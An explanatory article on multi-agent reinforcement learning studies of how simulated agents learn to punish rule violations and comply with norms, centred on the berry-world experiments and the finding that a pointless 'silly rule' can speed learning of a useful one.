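# Learned sanctioning and compliance in multi-agent reinforcement learning

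## What do punishment, compliance and norms mean for learning agents?

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, several programs called agents learn at the same time by trial and error in a shared environment. Researchers who study learned sanctioning and compliance put agents with no initial concept of a rule into small simulated societies. They observe whether the agents learn to punish one another for certain acts and to avoid the acts that draw punishment. Much of this work takes up questions from anthropology and law about how groups keep order without police or courts. Some of it comes from engineers who expect machines with different owners to share roads and buildings with people.

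In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) trained agents to forage in a simulated field. The agents learned to avoid one kind of berry because others punished them for eating it. If the punishers left, an agent that still avoided the berry might have adopted the rule in some lasting sense, or it might just not have discovered that eating the berry no longer brings punishment. To distinguish these explanations, we need to know what the agent learned and how.

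### How one agent learns

At each time step, an agent receives an observation, takes an action and gets a numerical reward. In the berry world, the observation is a 15-by-15-pixel picture of the ground around the agent. The actions are basic ones, such as stepping forward, turning left or firing a beam that takes points from whoever it hits. The agent's policy is the learned mapping from what it has observed to the probability of each action. A neural network computes the policy, and training adjusts the network's weights to make actions that led to more reward more likely. Köster and colleagues stress that the network starts with no representation of "norm", "punishment" or "approval". At that point, the agent has not even learned how the pixels relate to its own movements.

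Later rewards count for less than earlier ones, and a discount factor, γ, sets how much less. Köster and colleagues used 0.99, so a point that arrives in ten steps counts for 0.90 of a point now, and one that arrives in a hundred steps counts for 0.37.

Because consequences come late, the agent also learns a value estimate, a prediction of the discounted reward still to come. One common form of the learning rule appears in Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, the work that brought this style of simulation to the study of cooperation:

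Q(o, a) ← Q(o, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(o′, a′) − Q(o, a) ]

Here Q(o, a) is the estimated worth of action a when the agent sees o, r is the reward that followed, o′ is what the agent sees next, the maximum runs over the actions a′ open to it there, and α is a small step size. The bracket measures how far the outcome beat or missed the estimate. A punishment enters as a large negative r. Repeated updates then carry the loss backwards, from the moment of the hit to the moments before it, until eating the berry itself has a low estimate. (The berry agents used a related method, in which one network outputs both a policy and a value estimate, but the comparison of outcome with prediction does the same job there.)

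Punishment works only if the learner can connect the loss to the punished act. Working out which earlier action caused a later gain or loss is the credit assignment problem, and delay makes it hard in a way that discounting does not capture. A loss that arrives a hundred steps late still counts for more than a third of its size after discounting, but by then the agent has eaten other berries and met other agents, and any of those events could look like the cause.

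An agent also has to try different actions to first discover that a berry is worth points or that a beam is harmful. Leibo and colleagues' agents chose every action at random when training began, and about one in ten by the end. After the punishers have left, an agent that never tries the forbidden berry again gets no direct evidence that eating it has become safe.

### Several learners in one world

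With more than one agent the setting becomes a Markov game. It has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions for each agent, a rule giving the probability of each next state from the current state and everybody's actions together, and a separate reward function for each agent. The game is partially observed when each agent sees only part of the state, as with the window of pixels above. Agent i then learns a policy that makes its own expected discounted return as large as it can:

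Vᵢ = E[ rᵢ(0) + γ rᵢ(1) + γ² rᵢ(2) + … ]

The number in brackets after each r is the time step, and the expectation E averages over chance and all the agents' choices. No agent is rewarded for the group's total.

Suppose a forbidden but harmless berry is worth b points, and eating it adds p to the probability of a punishment that takes away c points k steps later. By the formula, eating is then worth b − p·γᵏ·c, which becomes negative once p exceeds b/(γᵏ·c). In the berry study, a berry was worth 4 points and a punishment took away 35, so an extra risk of about 11 percent would cancel the gain if punishment were immediate. If it came fifty steps later, the figure would be about 19 percent. This is only a sketch, since a smaller risk would be enough if a permitted berry grew a few steps away and the agent gave up very little by abstaining. The agent's estimates drift towards the answer as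 it collects rewards, without it doing the calculation.

However, p depends on the other agents' policies rather than on the landscape, and those agents are also learning. While they fire at random, they hit eaters and abstainers alike, p is close to zero, and the punishments carry no information about the berry. Once they learn to aim at violators, p rises, and if they leave, it falls back to zero. Eating the same berry can therefore bring a net gain early in training, a net loss in the middle and a net gain again later.

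Leibo and colleagues describe each agent's environment as non-stationary because the agent treats the others as part of the world, so their learning appears to it as changes in the world. They also point out that these agents do not reason about one another's learning. Such an agent therefore punishes if doing so has brought it reward, not in order to reform an offender.

### A norm as classification plus enforcement

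Much of this literature draws its distinction between a norm and a mere hazard from Hadfield and Weingast (2014). *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* seeks to explain order without presupposing a government. It defines social norms as a community's evaluations of behaviour, which mark some acts as good and others as bad. The evaluations are social because one expects any representative member to share them. A normative social order exists when conduct follows these evaluations as an equilibrium, roughly a pattern that nobody gains by leaving while the others keep to it. The definition does not require a particular means of enforcement, which may be disapproval, a refusal to trade, retaliation or organized force.

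Their model explains why people must share the classification. A seller deals with two buyers and can profit by cheating either one. The seller loses enough to be deterred only if both buyers stop trading for a period. Neither buyer can see what the other counts as cheating, so they need a public standard for when to boycott. That standard must also agree with each buyer's own view often enough to make joining the boycotts worthwhile, since each will sometimes have to give up trade over a wrong done to the other.

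Third-party punishment is punishment by an agent that the violation did not harm. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) treat it as a mark of human societies in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, an earlier version of the berry study. They contrast it with cooperation among other primates, which is much more limited and rooted in reciprocity. All punishment for eating the berry is third-party punishment, because the poison harms only the eater and food is too plentiful for one agent's eating to leave another short.

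The same 2020 paper put Hadfield and Weingast's account into a form that can be simulated. A binary classification scheme labels every action as punishable or not, and an enforcement scheme penalizes agents that take punishable actions. A norm is thus a classification of behaviour as permitted or forbidden that a group backs with sanctions. Both schemes are necessary because labels don't deter agents unless they are enforced, and agents can't learn which actions are forbidden if the penalties are unrelated to the labels.

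A norm forbids an act without making it impossible, as a wall would. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds that distinction into a test world where a newcomer has to work out a hidden local rule. Every forbidden move stays physically possible, so the newcomer cannot discover the rule by finding out which moves the world blocks. A violation brings a public mark and subtracts a fixed penalty from the newcomer's task reward. The environment applies this penalty automatically, whereas in the berry world an agent escapes punishment unless another agent catches it, so enforcement there can be good, bad or absent.

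Not every harmful act is a sanction. In one of Leibo and colleagues' games, two agents gather apples, and each can fire a beam that temporarily removes the other from play after two hits. The agents learned to use the beam heavily where apples were scarce, since an agent left alone can take them all. This is aggression because it doesn't enforce a rule. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, use a similar beam as a sanction. It counts as one because they assume all agents have common knowledge of which events are sanctions. They compare it to a car horn, which bothers drivers mostly because they know what a honk means. In their scheme, any moment when one agent could punish another is a sanctioning opportunity, and choosing not to punish counts as approval.

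*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) offers a rival definition based on sanctions. A behaviour is normative when a conventional pattern of sanctioning encourages it, or discourages its opposite, across a large group of strangers. A pattern is conventional if people reproduce it because of precedent. Under this definition, sanctions can start before anyone has announced a classification. The choice of definition matters a good deal for agents that have to form a rule from one another's reactions, but it matters little for the berry study, because the experimenters wrote the classification themselves.

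### Content, enforcement and compliance

An agent in such a world might learn which acts a rule forbids, learn to enforce the rule, or learn to comply with it. In the berry world, an agent can learn to enforce the rule or comply with it without learning what it forbids. An agent that eats a forbidden berry looks a different colour to the other agents, but not to itself. A punisher can therefore become very effective by chasing agents of that colour, without ever linking the colour to a berry. A complier can learn to avoid a pink berry because losses tend to follow eating it, and never punish anyone. The same agent can also punish others often and regularly break the rule itself.

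The 2020 paper defines compliance behaviourally, as avoiding whatever the group's scheme makes punishable. It does not assume that the agent understands what a rule is or prefers to obey one. Compliance in this sense is easy to measure by counting berries, but it is also easy to achieve, since an agent that stood still for a whole episode would comply perfectly. Köster and colleagues therefore also tracked the group's total reward, which would be low if agents avoided poison only by not foraging.

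The berry experiments set the content of the norms in advance so that the researchers could vary it and see how enforcement and compliance responded. Similarly, in medieval Iceland a "lawspeaker" declared the rules and private people enforced them. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) instead study how agents learn what the norms are. Their agents assume from the start that the group shares some set of norms that most members obey, and they infer which ones from the compliance and violations they observe. Newcomers learn the existing norms quickly, and groups whose members begin with different beliefs can converge on one set.

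Much depends on that opening assumption, and a plain reinforcement learner has nothing like it. This difference matters once the punishers have left. An agent with explicit beliefs about rules could in principle represent a rule as still in force even though nobody currently enforces it. A policy learned only from rewards need not distinguish between a rule being in force and being enforced.

### Why a matrix game is not enough

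Game theorists studied punishment and cooperation long before deep learning, mostly with matrix games, in which each player picks one move and a table gives the payoffs. In a standard Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators get 3 points each, two defectors get 1 each, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 4 while the cooperator gets 0. To study enforcement, modellers add a "punish" move that reduces the payoffs of both the punisher and the target. A matrix game is a Markov game with a single state that both players fully observe.

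Simple models of norms allow exact results. In *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas*, Puelma Touzel (2026) represents a norm as a pair of policies, one prescribing a player's own behaviour and the other describing the other player's, and works out when following the norm is rational. The standard example is two drivers who meet at a crossing and obey a traffic light. Under suitable payoffs and signals, each driver does best by obeying if the other does, even though the model includes no punishment. Puelma Touzel notes that this theory and the deep-learning experiments have developed as separate traditions, and writes the theory in Markov-game terms to connect them.

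The payoff table leaves out how agents carry out a move. Leibo and colleagues argue that cooperation is a property of whole policies and comes in degrees. They trained agents on the apple game and on a hunting game in which two wolves share the reward if both are near the prey when it is captured. They then computed a payoff table for each game from the scores of cooperative and uncooperative policies, and both tables were Prisoner's Dilemmas. Yet the same change to the set-up could encourage cooperation in one game and discourage it in the other. The tables could not have predicted this difference, because both showed the same type of dilemma.

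In the berry world, agents have no single action for punishing a violator. An agent has to spot a marked agent among the pixels, chase it, turn to face it and fire before it gets away, and the sequence of actions is different every time. The chase takes time away from eating, so whether punishing is worthwhile depends on how skilled the punisher has become. Agents also make mistakes even when no one adds noise to the model. An agent that misreads a colour fires at an innocent neighbour, and both lose points.

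The usual methods for solving matrix games do not work for models this detailed, so researchers train populations of agents and report what happens. Köster and colleagues concede that their populations of twelve agents are too small to reflect human societies accurately. But the detail lets researchers observe the order in which agents acquire abilities. An agent can learn to avoid a berry because of punishment only after other agents have learned to punish competently, and a model that gives every player a ready-made "punish" move skips that stage.

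## How do agents learn to punish violations and avoid punishment?

In the berry world, one colour of berry is poisonous, but an agent can hardly discover this alone because the harm comes long after it eats the berry. Köster and colleagues trained some populations of agents with a rule against eating that berry and others without one, then compared how much time the agents spent poisoned. Most of what the agents learned follows from a few numbers in the set-up.

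### The berry world

The world is a grid of 33 by 12 squares, and an agent sees less than half of it at a time. Berries come in 24 colours and grow back fast enough that agents do not compete for them. An agent eats a berry by stepping onto its square, which earns 4 points. A pink berry also earns 4 points, but a hundred steps later the agent becomes poisoned, and each berry it eats from then on earns only 1 point. Pink berries differ from the others only in colour, and agents cannot see whether they or others are poisoned.

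Each population has twelve agents, each with its own neural network that starts from random weights. Eight of the twelve are chosen at random for each 1,000-step episode. Each network learns only from its own agent's experience, so what one agent learns about the pink berry isn't copied to the others. Training lasts about a billion steps, or a million episodes.

Any agent can fire a beam at a neighbour, and the target of a hit loses 35 points. Under the important rule, an agent that eats a pink berry appears to the others in a different colour. This mark stays until another agent hits it. An agent gains 15 points for hitting a marked agent and loses 20 for hitting an unmarked one. In the no-rules condition, no agent is marked, so the shooter loses 20 points for every hit. Another condition also has a silly rule, which forbids one harmless berry. Each population stays in the same condition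 throughout its training.

### Why agents do not discover the poison alone

Suppose, for illustration, that an agent eats a berry every five steps. Once poisoned, it loses 3 points on each berry. These losses begin a hundred steps after it eats the pink berry, when a point is worth only about 0.37 of a point now. Over a long stretch of foraging, they still total about 22 discounted points, compared with the 4 gained from the pink berry. The agent therefore already has an incentive to avoid pink berries, and would do so without any rule if it knew about the poison.

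The agent eats about twenty other berries in the hundred steps before the poison takes effect. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) calls this kind of problem delayed reinforcement, a term from behavioural psychology. One early action determines the outcome, and the choices made in between have little influence on it, so the agent has to disregard them to learn the connection. But most learning methods use recency as a rule of thumb and give the credit or blame to whatever the agent did shortly before the outcome, which in the berry world means the harmless berries it ate last. Over many episodes this misplaced blame should spread across all the colours, but the agent still has to distinguish the true signal from it.

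The harm from the poison is also unusually hard to notice. The poison makes the agent's rewards smaller but never negative, and rewards can drop for other reasons, such as wandering into a patch with few berries. If the poisoning lasts until the episode ends, only the first pink berry does any harm. An agent that eats 200 berries of random colours in an episode would eat about eight pink ones, and the last seven would seem no better or worse than any other berry.

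The training method probably makes matters worse. It comes from Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *IMPALA*, who designed it to learn from many copies of a world running at once. Programs that play the game send stretches of experience to a learner, which then updates the network. In the simplest case, training moves the value estimate at step s towards this target:

target(s) = r(s) + γ r(s+1) + … + γⁿ⁻¹ r(s+n−1) + γⁿ V(s+n)

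Here r is the reward at each step, γ is the discount factor, n is the number of steps left in the stretch, and V(s+n) is the network's estimate of the rewards after the stretch. Only rewards inside the stretch count directly, because V stands in for later ones.

Köster and colleagues used stretches of 100 steps, and the poison also takes 100 steps to work, so a pink berry and its first bad effect never fall in the same stretch. The lost reward can affect the estimate for the berry only if V is already lower for an agent that has recently eaten something pink. This requires the network's memory to retain the berry's colour before any reward has reinforced doing so. It is hard to say how much of the difficulty comes from this and how much from the twenty berries in between, since a longer delay makes both worse.

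Punishment can avoid most of these problems. If it comes ten steps after the agent eats the berry, both events fall in the same stretch about nine times out of ten. The agent has eaten perhaps two other berries by then, and the loss of 35 points still counts for almost 32 after discounting. The loss also stands out because nothing else in this environment takes away so many points at once.

### What violations and punishments are worth

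If an agent has not learned about the poison and would otherwise eat nothing, it stops gaining from pink berries once eating one adds more than 4/35, or about 11 percentage points, to the risk of a hit. Usually it can eat something else, so by abstaining it loses only the time it takes to reach another berry. At one berry every five steps, a step is worth 0.8 points. An agent that makes a two-step detour gives up 1.6 points, so the detour is worthwhile if eating the pink berry would add more than 1.6/35, or about 5 percentage points, to the risk. Detours are often short because 23 other colours grow in abundance.

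Enforcement this weak might deter an agent that already knew the odds of punishment, but it would be a poor way to teach an agent those odds. If others punished one violation in twenty, an agent would on average eat nineteen pink berries without being punished for each one that drew a punishment. Köster and colleagues point out that trial-and-error learning works better when punishment is swift and certain. A group may therefore need to punish much more reliably to teach the rule than to make obeying it worthwhile.

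The punisher's sums are stricter. Let q be the share of its targets that carry a mark. A hit then brings on average

15q − 20(1 − q) = 35q − 20

points, which is positive only if q is above 20/35, or about 57 percent. This leaves out the time spent on the chase. If a chase takes ten steps, the punisher gives up about 8 points' worth of berries at the pace assumed above, and q has to exceed 28/35, or 80 percent. Even with a target that is certain to be marked, a chase of 19 steps or more would cost more in missed berries than the hit would bring in.

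For the group as a whole, every hit is a loss:

| Target | Change for the punisher | Change for the target | Change for the group |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Marked | +15 | −35 | −20 |
| Unmarked | −20 | −35 | −55 |

A correct hit in effect transfers 35 points from the violator to the punisher, who loses 20 points for firing, so the group loses 20 overall. When a hit is mistaken, the target still loses 35 points and the punisher 20, but the punisher gains nothing, so the group loses 55.

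Despite these losses, punishment can increase the group's total score. A poisoned agent gets 3 points less for each berry, so a correct hit makes up for its loss if it saves the group from eating about seven berries while poisoned. A mistaken hit loses as many points as eating eighteen such berries. One pink berry eaten early in an episode can reduce the reward from well over a hundred later ones, so even a lot of punishment can be worthwhile if it deters agents from eating pink berries. A hit doesn't stop the agent that has just eaten a pink berry from being poisoned, so the group benefits only if agents avoid pink berries later.

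Because a hit removes the mark, when two agents chase the same violator, the slower one may hit it after it is no longer marked and lose 20 points. A marked violator can also eat a second pink berry before it is hit without incurring a second punishment, since one hit clears the mark. An agent that cannot see its own mark would find this hard to exploit.

### With the rule and without it

In the no-rules condition, the agents never learned to avoid the poisonous pink berry, even though they had a good reason to. The time they spent poisoned did not fall over a million episodes of training. Under the important rule, time spent poisoned quickly fell below the no-rules level. Köster and colleagues also found that, after the initial learning period, groups with this rule earned more total reward than groups without a rule, even after subtracting the reward lost through punishment.

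The groups with a rule must have scored higher because of foraging, not because their members collected rewards for hitting each other. The researchers had rewarded agents for punishing, but each hit still lowered the group's total by at least 20 points. The extra points most likely came from berries that agents ate at full value because they weren't poisoned.

In the 2020 version of the study, Köster and colleagues compare the rule to a cooking practice among some Latin American groups, who add a handful of ash to the pot when they prepare maize. The ash helps the body absorb niacin, which prevents a disease called pellagra. The cooks generally can't give this reason and say that it is their tradition. The researchers write that the norm contains the information about cause and effect, and individuals only need a reason to follow it.

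In the berry world, though, the researchers knew which berry was poisonous and wrote the norm to forbid it. If they had forbidden only a harmless berry, the group would have spent effort on enforcement and been poisoned as before. The comparison therefore shows that agents can learn to follow a good rule that is already in place, and that the benefits outweigh the effort of enforcing it. It doesn't show how a group without such knowledge would arrive at the right rule.

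### The order in which the skills appear

At the start of training, the agents act at random and sometimes shoot their neighbours. They first learn to stop hitting unmarked agents. This is the easiest lesson because the shooter loses 20 points as a direct result of its own action. The group's total reward rises quickly as these mistaken hits disappear. They disappear fastest in the no-rules condition, where an agent only has to learn that hitting others never earns a reward. The important rule is harder to learn because an agent must shoot only when the target has the right colour.

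Hits on marked agents then become much more frequent. Köster and colleagues interpret this as growing skill at recognizing and catching violators. Many agents are still eating pink berries at this stage, so a competent punisher finds plenty of targets. A mark also stays until someone punishes the marked agent, so a group of poor punishers leaves violators for the first competent one to find.

The agents learn to comply only after that. They eat fewer forbidden berries, and the number of successful punishments falls at the same time. The simultaneous drop in violations suggests that punishments decline because there are fewer violators, not because agents have become less inclined to punish.

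The share of time that agents spend marked falls steadily through training, but this doesn't by itself show that they break the rule less often. A hit removes the mark, so the share would also fall if agents broke the rule as often as before and others hit them sooner. Köster and colleagues therefore rely on the count of forbidden berries to show that behaviour changed.

The change in enforcement makes the later change in eating possible. While agents fire at random, abstaining from the pink berry doesn't protect them. Abstaining becomes safer once mistaken hits die out, and the risk of eating the berry rises as punishers become skilled. Skilled punishers also act sooner, so the eater has eaten fewer other berries that it could mistake for the cause of the punishment.

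The environment's design partly determined this sequence. Agents can't see their own marks, and the no-rules populations show that the poison alone does not teach them to avoid the berry. The rule can therefore affect what an agent eats only through the hits it receives from others, so widespread compliance could not have come before fairly competent punishment. It was less certain that the agents would get that far. Each learned from raw pixels for its own reward, and nothing guaranteed that enough of them would become good punishers while there were still enough violators to practise on.

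Differences between populations fit the same account. Among the fifteen trained under the important rule, those that punished more during the first fifth of training spent less time poisoned during the second fifth. The correlation was strong (r = −0.79), and separate tests of single agents gave a similar one (r = −0.86). Köster and colleagues accept that the correlation between populations could be confounded and offer the single-agent tests as a remedy. Those tests remove the immediate influence of other agents' behaviour, but they don't rule out that some populations learned everything faster, and so punished and avoided the berry earlier without one causing the other. The comparison with the no-rules populations is better evidence of cause, because there the researchers changed the rule themselves.

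Köster and colleagues also plotted each population separately in the 2020 paper. In a few populations with only the important rule, agents learned to avoid mistaken hits but later went back to making them often, which the averages don't show. The researchers note that such instability is common in deep reinforcement learning. Each mistaken hit loses the group 55 points, so a relapse greatly reduces its total reward. Relapses also make the rule about the pink berry harder to learn, since agents that obey it start getting hit again.

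### What the researchers supplied

In this experiment, the environment supplied both the rule and the reward for enforcing it. It marked any agent that ate a pink berry and gave 15 points to any agent that hit a marked one. Köster and colleagues describe the reward for punishing as "exogenously determined and hefty". They don't claim to have shown that punishment would evolve, and they leave open whether the reward represents an inner drive to punish or some outside benefit.

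Whether agents learn to punish depends on these payoffs. Punishing gains points on average if the share of targets that are marked exceeds the points lost by firing divided by the points transferred from the violator, here 20/35. If the transfer were below 20 points, even hitting a marked target would leave the punisher with fewer points. Agents would then learn not to fire, just as they do with no rules, and the ban on the pink berry would go unenforced.

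Reducing the points an agent loses by firing would cause the opposite problem. If agents lost 5 points per shot instead of 20, they would gain on average by shooting whenever more than one target in seven carried a mark. They would have much less reason to check before firing, and would also hit agents that had eaten nothing forbidden. Köster and colleagues set the loss high to keep agents from punishing too eagerly. They suggest that it could stand for something the model leaves out, which is that others in a real group might punish a person who punishes the innocent.

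Joel Leibo and Raphael Köster, who both worked on the berry study, later helped to write a broader criticism of such models. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) objects that the modeller has to choose the rewards, usually with little to guide the choice, and that small shifts in their ordering may change the results dramatically. The berry study is open to this objection because the 2020 paper varied the number of players, the number of berry colours and the delay before the poison took effect, but not the payoffs for punishing. It is therefore unclear how far one could change the 15, 20 and 35 points before agents stopped learning to enforce the rule.

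In a plain-language account of the study, Köster and colleagues argue that a payoff matrix requires the modeller to know beforehand how everyone's choices combine to produce incentives. In the berry world, the researchers set what a berry and a hit were worth, but the agents had to learn for themselves how to earn the reward for a hit. How likely a violator was to be caught and how often a punisher hit the wrong agent depended on what the agents had learned, and both changed as they kept learning.

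## Why can a pointless rule help agents learn a useful one?

In the berry world, agents could not learn to avoid the poisonous pink berry until their neighbours had become good at punishing, and the neighbours could practise only when someone broke a rule. The useful rule forbade only one colour in 24, which limited the practice. Köster and colleagues therefore also trained populations with a second taboo, against a harmless berry. These populations learned to avoid the poisonous berry faster than those with the useful rule alone. In the middle of training they also earned more reward, although they spent some effort punishing a harmless act.

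Two of the researchers, Hadfield and Hadfield-Menell, made "the case for lots of silly rules" in the conference paper *Pervasive Spurious Normativity* (2016), when most scholars looked for a direct benefit in each norm. Two later simulations support the idea for different reasons. In the first, silly rules let members of a group find out whether anyone will punish at all. In the more recent berry world, they give punishers practice.

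### More practice for punishers

In the silly-rule condition, an agent that eats the forbidden harmless berry gets the same mark as one that eats the pink berry, and the payoffs for hitting either agent are the same. Agents that know nothing about the poison cannot tell which of the two rules matters.

Köster and colleagues argue that skill at punishing transfers from one rule to another, but compliance does not. Chasing and hitting a marked neighbour takes the same skill whatever the neighbour ate, so an agent that has practised on eaters of pink berries can punish eaters of the other berry without further learning. An agent that has learned to pass by pink berries still has to learn about the other colour separately. A second taboo gives agents one more thing to avoid, but it also gives them more practice at punishing, which helps enforce both rules. If they become good at punishing early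 enough, they can learn both prohibitions sooner than they would have learned one alone.

The amount of practice does not quite double, because a marked agent that breaks a rule again does not become a second target. Suppose again that agents eat a berry of random colour every five steps. An unmarked agent then breaks a rule after about 120 steps on average if there is one forbidden colour, and after about 60 if there are two. If a mark lasts T steps before somebody hits the agent, the hits come every T + 120 steps under one rule and every T + 60 under two:

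| Steps a mark lasts (T) | Agents marked, one rule | Agents marked, two rules | Extra hits with the second rule |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 300 | 71% | 83% | 17% |
| 60 | 33% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 8% | 14% | 86% |

On these figures, the second rule adds little practice while punishers are slow, since most agents carry a mark anyway. It adds much more once punishers become quick, when violators would otherwise start to become scarce.

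The second rule also makes any given neighbour more likely to have a mark, so punishing can earn an agent a net reward earlier in training, while it still misreads colours. Populations with a silly rule might therefore punish more both because they have practised more and because punishing earns more reward. The experiment does not separate these effects.

### Two rules against one

Köster and colleagues compared fifteen populations under both rules with fifteen under the important rule alone. Early in training, the agents with two rules ate more forbidden berries and punished each other more, as one would expect with twice as many forbidden colours. Both numbers then fell faster than in the one-rule populations and reached a lower level. Late in training, the agents with two rules also spent less time poisoned.

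To test whether the groups were better off overall, the researchers divided training into ten bins of about 100 million steps each. They compared the total reward of the two sets of populations in every bin, after subtracting what agents lost through punishment. Each population counted as one data point, because agents that train together influence one another. The silly-rule populations earned significantly more in three of the ten bins:

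| Bin | Steps (millions) | t(28) | p | p after correction for ten tests |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fourth | 300–400 | 3.94 | 0.0005 | 0.005 |
| Fifth | 400–500 | 3.26 | 0.003 | 0.03 |
| Sixth | 500–600 | 2.43 | 0.022 | 0.22 |

The correction multiplies each p-value by ten, because a difference is more likely to appear by chance in ten tests than in one. The differences in the fourth and fifth bins remain significant after the correction, but the difference in the sixth does not. The difference in the fourth bin is large, about 1.4 times the typical spread between populations in the same condition.

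When agents had only the important rule, more punishment early on was strongly correlated with less poisoning later (r = −0.79). The correlation was weaker and not statistically significant when the silly rule was added (r = −0.39, p = 0.15). Tests of single agents gave a similar result.

In an earlier version of the paper, *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2021) reported a correlation of −0.5 for the silly-rule populations (p = 0.057). They suggested that the silly rule had pushed all these populations towards high rates of punishment, leaving too little variation for a strong correlation. This is plausible, but with only fifteen populations in each condition, chance could also explain why one correlation is weaker than the other (p is about 0.11 by a standard test). The comparison between conditions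 is again better evidence of cause. It shows that adding the silly rule increased early punishment and reduced later poisoning, though the extra punishment may not fully explain the drop in poisoning.

### Larger groups, more colours and longer delays

In the 2020 version of the study, Köster and colleagues found that the silly rule helped more when groups were larger, when there were more berry colours, and when the poison took longer to act. With more colours, each forbidden berry is rarer, so punishers meet fewer violators when there is only one rule. A longer delay makes it harder for agents to learn from the poison itself, so they depend more on punishment.

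The result for group size is harder to interpret. The researchers suggest that crowding helps agents learn to enforce rules because they are closer to marked neighbours and see more violations and punishments. But those advantages also exist when only the important rule applies. One might have expected a silly rule to matter most in small groups, where violators are scarce.

The benefit also did not rise steadily as the researchers increased these settings. If only practice mattered, the results should have been more regular. The populations differ so much that some of the irregularity could be noise, so the variations in settings support the practice explanation only loosely.

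The silly rule also seemed to make learning more stable. The 2020 relapses into mistaken punishment all occurred in populations with only the important rule. This might be because an agent that often meets both marked and unmarked neighbours is regularly reminded of the difference. If relapses also occurred in the 2022 runs, a few failing populations could account for part of the gap in average reward. The silly rule would then be preventing breakdowns in a few populations as well as speeding up learning in the rest.

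### Silly rules as evidence about the group

*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) had already given a different reason why silly rules might help. Agents in its model know every rule from the start and need no skill to punish, but they do not know how many others will punish. Silly rules let them find out with little loss.

The main example of pointless rules comes from an ethnography of the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers, keep the arrows warm in smoke and make far more than they need. Over nine foraging trips, they carried 402 arrows and used nine. One man makes his arrows much longer and decorates them with bright feathers. The others mock him, and he does not socialize with the rest of the village. Their reaction is good evidence that the customs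 are rules, since people would be unlikely to mock a man for departing from a mere habit.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call a rule important if one agent's compliance directly benefits another, as with a speed limit. The ban on the pink berry would be silly by that definition, because the poison harms only the agent that eats it. But the berry study counts the ban as important because it protects the would-be eater.

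In the model, agents meet in random pairs, with one as the potential victim of a violation and the other as a bystander. A third agent, the scofflaw, decides whether to break a rule drawn at random from the group's set. Some members always punish violations when they are bystanders and the rest never do. Punishers give up a small amount, c, in each interaction to signal that they will punish, and the scofflaw obeys only if the bystander is a punisher. The victim gains 1 point if the scofflaw obeys an important rule and loses 1 if it breaks one, but gets 0 either way if the rule is silly. Members can leave the group at any time and get 0, so if c is 0, staying is worthwhile only if more than half of the members are punishers.

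Each agent estimates the share of punishers from two counts, α for punishers and β for non-punishers. It expects the next bystander to punish with probability α/(α + β), and adds 1 to the appropriate count after each interaction. The density d is the share of interactions governed by silly rules. The researchers treat these as extra interactions that take place between the important ones, and adjust the discount factor to keep the value of the important ones the same:

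γ_d = 1 − (1 − d)(1 − γ)

If signalling is free, more silly rules are always better for the agents. The proof considers an agent that watches 1/√(1 − d) interactions, where d is the density of silly rules, and then decides whether to stay. The expected number of important interactions among them is √(1 − d). At a density of 0.99, the agent sees ten bystanders and faces an average of 0.1 important interactions, and at 0.9999 it sees a hundred and faces 0.01. As d approaches 1, the agent can learn the share of punishers almost exactly while risking almost nothing.

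When members lose points by signalling, the benefit of silly rules depends on how much the members already know. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues first simulated groups of 100 in which 60 percent were punishers and everyone started as if they had already seen 30 bystanders punish and 20 not punish. Silly rules made these groups shrink and collapse more often, because there was little left to learn. A member gains only 0.1 points on average from each important interaction, since it is the victim half the time and then expects 0.2 points. At a density of 0.9, there are ten interactions for every important one, so a punisher that loses 0.02 points in each interaction loses 0.2 points for every 0.1 it gains.

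The results reversed when the researchers made members less confident in their initial estimate by giving them starting counts of 1.2 and 0.8. The estimate is still 60 percent, but meeting a single non-punisher reduces it to 40 percent, compared with 59 percent under the larger counts. An unlucky early encounter can therefore lead members to leave a group that would have protected them. With a low signalling cost and a silly-rule density of 0.9, about three-quarters of the groups survived for the time needed for 250 important interactions, with about 50 members on average. Groups with fewer silly rules either collapsed or lost most of their members before stabilizing.

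In a third simulation, the researchers also cut the share of punishers to 40 percent, so that members were better off leaving. Groups with many silly rules collapsed sooner. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues count this as an advantage, because members stop losing points in a group that no longer protects them.

This argument concerns groups whose members already know how to enforce rules, whereas the agents in the berry world start without even knowing what a punishment is. But both simulations assume that agents who enforce one rule also enforce the others. In the 2018 model, a punisher punishes every kind of violation. If people policed dress strictly but ignored theft, a newcomer who watched them enforce the dress code would become too confident that they would also punish a thief.

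### How well does the practice explanation hold up?

The berry experiment also builds this link between rules into the environment. All violators turn the same colour, whichever berry they ate, so punishers never have to generalize from one rule to another. The experiment therefore shows what can happen if enforcement carries over completely, but not how far it would carry over if agents had to recognize different violations for themselves.

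Some evidence suggests that people's habits of punishment carry over between norms. In *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation*, Désilets, Brisson and colleagues (2026) asked 314 people in Quebec how they would react to a set of everyday violations. Participants then saw how others had reacted to a different set, mostly with gossip, avoidance or confrontation depending on their group, and judged the first set again. Among those who had seen mostly gossip, the estimated probability of choosing gossip rose from 2.6 to 6.0 percent, compared with a rise of about one percentage point in each of the other groups. The effects for avoidance and confrontation were smaller and less consistent.

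This carry-over differs from the one in the berry world. The participants learned to prefer one reaction over another by watching. They only had to say what they would do, and none of them got better at catching violators.

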